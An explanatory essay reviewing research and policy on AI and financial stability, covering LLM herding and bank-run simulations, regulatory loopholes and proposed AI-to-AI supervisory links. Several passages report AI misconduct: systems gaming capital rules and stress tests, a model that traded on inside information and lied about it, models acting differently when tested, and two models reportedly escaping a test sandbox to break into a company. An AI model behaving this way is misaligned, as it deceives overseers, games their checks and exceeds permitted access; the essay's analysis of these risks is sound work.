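A run can also start when investors ignore what they know and copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2026) tested LLMs for this kind of herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment by Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see all earlier trades. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

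The experiment has two versions. In the first, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so investors always do best by following their own signals. In the second, the market maker doubts that there is any news and adjusts the price slowly, so copying others can be profitable.

| | Finance professionals | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Price adjusts fully** | | |
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Same trade whatever the signal (cascade) | 19% | 9% |
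| **Price adjusts slowly** | | |
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal (cascade) | 12% | 0% |

Even the few cascades among LLMs went against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading might produce fewer bubbles.

But the LLMs avoided herding largely because they overlooked useful information. In one round of the second version, with the price at 62, most earlier trades had been purchases. An investor who considered those trades would have valued the asset at 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, and would have bought in either case. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and chose to sell on a bad signal. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would pay, the models herded in 47% of their decisions. A bank would want its system to use all the information available, so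 a more capable trader could herd more than these models did. Such a trader would be closer to the "rational maximising agent" in Danielsson and Uthemann's argument.

The models also failed when information arrived in an unfamiliar form. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the LLMs followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours reversed, they did so only 51% of the time, and a quarter of all decisions were plain errors. Claude 3.5 made all of those errors, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as it had with the usual colours. The test gives some support to the worry that AI is least reliable in unusual conditions, but it also suggests that better models may overcome this particular weakness.

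In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, Liu objected that almost all the information available to AI is public. If so, it is unclear what private signal a real AI trader would follow. Nagaraj and Lee also note that no experiment has tested whether agents defer to one another more under stress. If they do, a population of them can fail together even without a common shock.

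### When withdrawals feed on themselves

The mutual fund game ends after one decision, whereas *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) lets a run develop over time. Fifteen LLM depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw from a bank. They cannot communicate, but they see the bank's finances after the previous round. The bank would survive if the depositors stayed. It pays withdrawals first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount.

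In five simulations with each of seven leading models, the bank failed 77% of the time. In a second game, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of simulations. These games are the closest of the experiments to the stigmergic coordination that Danielsson describes, because each withdrawal makes the bank's accounts look worse to the other agents.

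The failure rates are not forecasts, because Fu and colleagues chose the banks' finances so that both survival and failure were possible. They also ran no human comparison group. Their agents reported a probability of withdrawing, and a random draw then decided whether they withdrew. An agent that reports only 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing within twelve rounds, so the method can turn mild doubt into a run. But the doubt was not always mild, as the average reported probability climbed towards 53%. Healthier finances did not help much. In a test of these with four of the models, the bank survived only 3 of 20 simulations.

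Assurance about the other depositors did help. When agents could form a coalition whose members committed to leaving their money in and had to give notice before withdrawing it, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. This suggests the runs came largely from fear of what others would do, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's account, and less from a misreading of the bank's finances.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, also use LLM depositors, but as stand-ins for people. The depositors read and write posts on a network modeled on Twitter activity during the US bank failures of March 2023. Across 4,900 combinations of settings and random seeds, together with full LLM simulations, closer connections among depositors made runs more likely and faster even when the bank's finances were the same. Trouble spread abruptly from bank to bank once about 10% of information spilled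 over between them. The model also reproduced the order in which Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed. Because the LLM was chosen for its resemblance to human depositors, the results support the general claim that faster communication speeds up runs, but not the claim that AI depositors would run more readily than people.

### From a game to a bank's treasury

In all these games, researchers supply the rules, and the agents have few actions to choose from. A treasury system would have to work out for itself how much its bank might lose, who else was exposed and how fast they could sell. Its goal would also differ, because a bank in a crisis puts survival first, whereas Anand and colleagues told their LLM agents to maximise their return. An agent told to put survival first might redeem much earlier, but none of these experiments tested this.

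The choice of AI also matters. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, notes that generative AI gets most of the attention but that other types can be more important in finance. Q-learning is one of these, though banks would probably use something far more complex. Among LLMs, results vary with the model and the set-up. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLMs traded an asset at prices close to its fundamental value and produced no large bubbles. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM traders reproduced familiar human patterns that destabilised the market, and that changing their instructions could alter those patterns. A bank's instructions may therefore matter as much as the model it buys.

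### Does one shared model mean one decision?

The risk monoculture argument requires that institutions using the same model act alike. The mutual fund game is a demanding test of this because all the LLM agents shared a model, instructions and information. They still made different choices in the middle range. Anand and colleagues trace these differences to tiny numerical variations between calls to the model when several lines of reasoning looked equally good.

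Such a split offers limited protection. The neutral wording lowered redemptions across the group, so an update to a shared model or to standard instructions might move every user in the same direction at once. Agents can also follow the same rule and still act differently. In Hansen and Lee's second version, three of the four models followed their own signal in every decision, but their trades differed because their signals did. If the agents had all read the same public news, as Liu expects of real AI traders, the same rule would have produced the same trade.

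Fu and colleagues' results show that a bank's survival can depend heavily on which supplier's model the agents use. All the agents in a simulation used the same model. The bank failed in all five simulations with four of the seven models, survived all five with DeepSeek's, and had mixed results with the other two. A financial system that relied on one supplier could therefore be more or less prone to runs depending on that supplier's model. A model's tendency to run or stay can change with the situation, however. With DeepSeek's model, the borrower defaulted in all five simulations of the lending game.

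Fu and colleagues did not mix models within a simulation, so their results don't show whether variety would have saved the banks. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which studies LLMs in a market of six traders over fifty periods, found that behavior varies greatly between models. It suggests that earlier experiments may have looked stable because their agents were too similar. If that is right, a market with several model suppliers could be less stable than one with a single supplier whose model tends to stay, contrary to the monoculture argument.

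## Can the authorities keep up?

Danielsson and Uthemann think that the central banks and regulators responsible for financial stability are falling behind private firms, which spend several orders of magnitude more on AI. The 2024 version cites a Bloomberg report that the median salary of data and AI specialists at US banks was $901,000 in 2022, which few public bodies could match. This gap could make a crisis more likely. A bank's AI system will consider the central bank's probable response when it decides whether to run or stay, and if it expects a slow response, running early may be its best choice.

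### Rules as a target

Firms adapt to the rules that regulators set. The Lucas critique holds that people change how they make decisions when policy changes, so a pattern measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart's law applies this to regulation, stating that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann point to banks that reported some of the highest capital levels before 2008 but failed because their capital was illusory or too small.

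Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to speed this up. Their 2025 policy brief, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, gives the example of the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's exposures relative to its capital. An AI system could search for contracts, perhaps derivatives, that create the same leverage but count for less under the rule. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson adds that a system could adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test without making it safer. He calls this "adversarial compliance", since the most damaging moves stay within the law. Rules for individual banks are easy to exploit because firms know them in advance and they change slowly. Supervisors still rely largely on PDF reports, inspections and conversations, and a firm's own AI may have written the reports.

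A rule can also fail without anyone gaming it. The liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, based on regulators' assumptions about how fast money will leave. If AI-run treasuries withdraw funds faster than regulators assumed, a bank can satisfy the rule and still run out of cash. The authorities may notice nothing beforehand, because AI makes ordinary days calmer and their risk dashboards will reflect that calm.

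Regulators can use AI to look for loopholes too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) suggests using it to check the many overlapping rules for contradictions. But regulators have a harder task than firms because they have to find every important loophole, while a firm needs only one.

### One weak point is enough

Danielsson and Uthemann use the term "defender's dilemma" for an imbalance in attacks on the financial system. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while the defenders must watch the whole system, which takes far more resources. The attackers they have in mind are criminals, terrorists and above all hostile states, which could damage a rival's financial system and plausibly deny responsibility.

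Danielsson and Uthemann's category of malicious use also includes investors who seek profit at the system's expense, since anyone who knows that stress is coming can trade on it. The Hunt brothers' attempt to corner the silver market in the late 1970s caused extreme price swings. In January 2021, small investors coordinating on Reddit drove up GameStop's share price and inflicted huge losses on hedge funds that had bet against it. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that AI will find more complicated strategies, across several markets, that people have so far missed.

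Penalties such as prison or a lost bonus do not deter a program. In a test by Scheurer and colleagues, a language model instructed to obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it. Danielsson concludes that regulation now has two stages, in which the supervisor must control the firm and the firm must control its AI. Fines on the firm still work because they give managers a reason to restrict the system, but they work less well if managers can't predict what it will do. People also can't easily approve each decision, because the systems act too fast and competition rewards firms that take people out of the process.

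### Asking the machines how they would react

Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to run their own AI systems to help design rules and compare responses to a crisis. Such a system would need data that authorities often can't or won't share with one another. The policy brief proposes federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own computers and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A common model then combines them. Banks and authorities already use the method against fraud and money laundering. Federated learning would give each authority a wider view of the present, but it wouldn't show how institutions will behave in the next crisis, which is the most important gap.

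To narrow that gap, Danielsson and Uthemann propose AI-to-AI links, which an authority's system could use to query private systems about their responses to a hypothetical situation. The authority would add up the responses, estimate their effect on the market, send that estimate back to the private systems and repeat the query.

Suppose the authority asks the banks' systems how they would respond to a 5% fall in bond prices, and their planned sales would lower prices by another 3%. When the authority adds that further fall to the scenario, the systems plan more sales, which would lower prices by another 1.8%. If each round is 60% as large as the one before, the total fall settles at 12.5%. If each round is larger than the last, the fall never settles, and the authority has found a fire sale before it happens. It could then repeat the exercise with a loan programme or a bailout to see which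 one stops the selling.

The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people. In *Agents of change*, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) describes multi-round simulations that showed how market participants behave as they learn what the others are doing. With AI-to-AI links, the authorities could repeat such an exercise far more often, and they would query the systems that make the decisions instead of asking managers to predict what they would decide.

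Firms have reason to answer the questions dishonestly. A bank that wants help can have its system predict disaster unless the central bank steps in, and Danielsson and Uthemann say banks already do this in almost every crisis. They suggest putting the same question to several firms and varying the wording, so that a false answer stands out. This works better against one dishonest bank than against a whole industry that wants a bailout. Brunnermeier objects more broadly that an AI system's account of itself is "cheap talk", because nothing makes honesty its best strategy, and that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

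The links could also do harm in a live crisis. Sending the combined answers back gives every firm the same news at once, and in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, precise shared news can make "all run" an equilibrium again. Rehearsals on calm days carry less of this risk.

The policy brief also recommends that regulators keep what amounts to a register of AI use, recording which kind of model each division of a bank uses, who built it and what data trained it. If many treasuries depended on one supplier, the authorities would know where to expect simultaneous withdrawals. This is probably the cheapest of the proposals and the easiest to start. However, knowing a model's supplier gives only a rough idea of how the model will behave. In the European Central Bank experiment, copies of one model with identical instructions still made different choices, so a register would also need to cover instructions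 and test results.

### Support that arrives automatically

A standing facility is a central bank's permanent offer to lend or buy on announced terms. Central banks often prefer to judge each case separately, which lets them target their help and keeps banks from relying on it. Danielsson and Uthemann think case-by-case decisions will be too slow and propose facilities that release money without human approval when market indicators cross a set level. Large firms other than banks might need access too.

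Danielsson and Uthemann expect the promise of central bank intervention to reduce the need for it. If the central bank credibly promises to step in once prices drop by a certain amount, AI systems have nothing to gain from coordinating on strategies that pay only if prices drop further. Announcements of short-term interest rates work in the same way. Traders know that the central bank can enforce the rate, so it seldom has to.

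The formal model can illustrate the effect, although Danielsson and Uthemann do not make this calculation. Suppose the facility lets investors who stay through a crisis recover an amount *g*, so that they lose c − g instead of c. The marginal investor is indifferent when

θ*(b − c) + (1 − θ*)(g − c) = 0, which gives θ* = (c − g)/(b − g).

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the crisis threshold without a facility is 0.50. With g = 0.2, it falls to 0.375, so a system of strength 0.45 would survive, and the central bank would pay nothing because no crisis would occur. In the published version, Danielsson and Uthemann write that a facility would "raise the cut-off". This is probably a slip, since a higher cut-off (θ*) in their model means a more fragile system.

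The benefit depends on who receives the money. A central bank that buys bonds at a guaranteed price also helps the investors who sell. If those who run also gain 0.2, the advantage of staying disappears and the threshold remains at 0.50. A facility therefore has to favour those who keep their positions, for example by lending against bonds instead of buying them.

Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss, could also undo the gain. If banks respond to the facility by borrowing more, and the system's strength drops from 0.45 to 0.35, the system collapses despite the lower threshold. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit moral hazard by setting collateral requirements in advance and valuing the collateral below its market price. They also argue that a facility that prevents runs will rarely pay out, so it will do little to encourage risk-taking.

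Brunnermeier is less confident. He expects firms using AI to create the conditions that lead a central bank to provide cash, even when they are insolvent rather than temporarily short of cash. A published trigger would make this easier because firms would know which indicator to manipulate.

The policy brief describes a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's own AI simulates several interventions through the links and carries out the best one, automatically or under human supervision. This would be harder to game than a fixed trigger because firms couldn't be sure what the central bank would do, but that uncertainty would also weaken the promise that is supposed to stop them from running.

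### Who would build the systems?

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities will design their own AI, given the cost and the reorganisation required. They expect public-private partnerships, like those that already exist in fraud detection and credit risk analysis. Private firms would make most of the investment, and the authorities would query the firms' systems through links to them. A firm could keep its technology secret, because a regulator can compare the systems' responses without seeing how they are produced.

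But outsourcing has drawbacks. Commercial models perform better than those an authority could run on its own computers, but they give it less control over security and may leave it dependent on a foreign supplier. In the 2025 column that World Commerce Review reprinted, Danielsson recommends outsourcing critical AI functions while warning that doing so can keep an authority's staff from building the skills they need. The policy brief suggests using suppliers based in the authority's own country, which would help with sovereignty but leave the authority few to choose from.

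### What officials have taken up

Some of the response draws directly on the paper. *AI and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, cites the 2024 version and Danielsson's 2025 column. It summarises their report for the scientific committee advising the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. Like Danielsson and Uthemann, they want to adjust central bank liquidity facilities and give supervisors more staff and better technology. But most of their proposals are conventional, such as stronger circuit breakers (automatic pauses in trading), labels on financial products that use AI, and rules that make AI providers and users bear some of the risk. Their main proposals do not include AI-to-AI links.

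Other officials seem to have reached similar views independently. Breeden does not cite the paper in her June 2026 speech, but she warns that AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress. She also considers it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for every action. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Phoebe Seers of Reuters, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called the speech a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that members of parliament had already accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

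In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. He also raised the concern about risk monoculture, pointing to traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

The officials' priorities differ from Danielsson and Uthemann's. Breeden calls cyber attacks her most immediate concern, and the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, put cyber risk first in his letter to the G20 in August 2026. Breeden notes that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. A run by AI investors is therefore a future danger to prepare for, while models that find security flaws are already in use.

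Officials are also more interested in kill switches. Bailey called for one in September 2026, Popowicz reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). Breeden had already raised the possibility of guardrails to limit or stop trading across the whole market. In the 2024 version, Danielsson and Uthemann doubted that kill switches would work in most cases, because turning off one important AI system could leave trades unfinished and disrupt others unpredictably. Breeden's version avoids part of this objection, since Danielsson and Uthemann accept market-wide trading halts as an established way to prevent panic selling. But a trading halt does not stop a bank's treasury from cancelling credit lines.

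### Simpler rules and a human fallback

Brunnermeier presented his paper in August 2026 at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve's annual gathering of central bankers in Wyoming. He doesn't cite Danielsson and Uthemann, and starts from a different problem, which he calls "asymmetric understanding". AI systems can use a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions to learn how it thinks, but the central bank can't work out how the systems reach their decisions. He argues that in such a contest, finely tuned rules only give the better-informed side more to exploit.

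Brunnermeier therefore recommends strict, blunt rules, even though they penalise good and bad risks alike. He also expects the end of constructive ambiguity, the practice of staying vague about whether a central bank will rescue anyone, because AI will infer whatever officials hold back. Only a truly random element, within announced limits, would remain unpredictable. Danielsson and Uthemann also prefer clear promises to vagueness. Their simple triggered facility fits his advice fairly well, but their AI-designed intervention does not, because he considers AI-written rules too complex for the public to understand.

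He would also split markets into a fast venue for AI and a slower one for people. If AI trading failed, essential business could move to the human venue, which would make a kill switch more credible. He considers the switch partly an illusion without such a fallback, because algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity. The split would reduce liquidity on normal days. It covers only trading, so a separate venue for bonds would not replace loans that banks had stopped making to one another.

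In his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan questioned whether AI is so different. Human traders are also hard to understand and don't always do what their employers want, and finance already manages this with collateral, capital requirements and limits on leverage. People will also have AI to help them. To show that models differ, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. This is weak evidence about whether the same systems would sell the same bonds, but he also cited the European Central Bank experiment. He concluded that policy changes need more experience and debate.

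A stronger form of this scepticism holds that AI is one more innovation that changes financial services without changing the underlying system. Danielsson writes in his 2025 column that an authority that takes this view will probably leave AI to its IT or data department. He replies that AI, unlike earlier technology, makes decisions itself, so the work belongs with the staff responsible for financial stability. The strength of his reply depends on how much decision-making firms actually hand over to AI. If banks use it only for research and routine tasks, the sceptics will be largely right. The authorities therefore have a good reason to start with the register, which would show them how much firms have delegated.

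### Supervisors with the same blind spots

Danielsson has since reordered his concerns. His August 2026 slides list four vulnerabilities, with cyber attacks now first, followed by monoculture, weak supervision and the speed of AI-driven crises. He cites a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face without human direction.

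Most cyber attacks do not threaten the financial system. Danielsson and Uthemann see the danger in a "double coincidence", an attack that hits when the system is already under stress. A missing payment from a bank looks like a technical fault on a calm day, but on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash at the start of the Covid pandemic, it would have looked like evidence that the bank was insolvent. Attackers can wait for such a day, or create one by spreading a convincing fake report that a bank is failing. An attack on the payment system would also weaken the case for automatic central bank facilities, because the money might not reach the banks that needed it.

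The slides also raise a problem for the partnership proposal. Authorities generally can't build the most advanced models, so they must either buy from the suppliers that serve the banks or run less capable models on their own computers. Danielsson names one exception, the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. A supervisor is supposed to combine information from many firms and find risks that no single firm can see. If it uses the same model as the firms, it will miss what they miss, and may take their agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong.

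A supervisor could be better off with a weaker model than the banks use if its errors are independent of theirs. Suppose the banks' model misses one serious risk in ten. If the supervisor uses the same model, it misses the same risks, and 10% go unnoticed. If the supervisor's model misses one in five, but independently of the banks' model, only 2% go unnoticed. Full independence is unlikely, however, because the models share so much training data.
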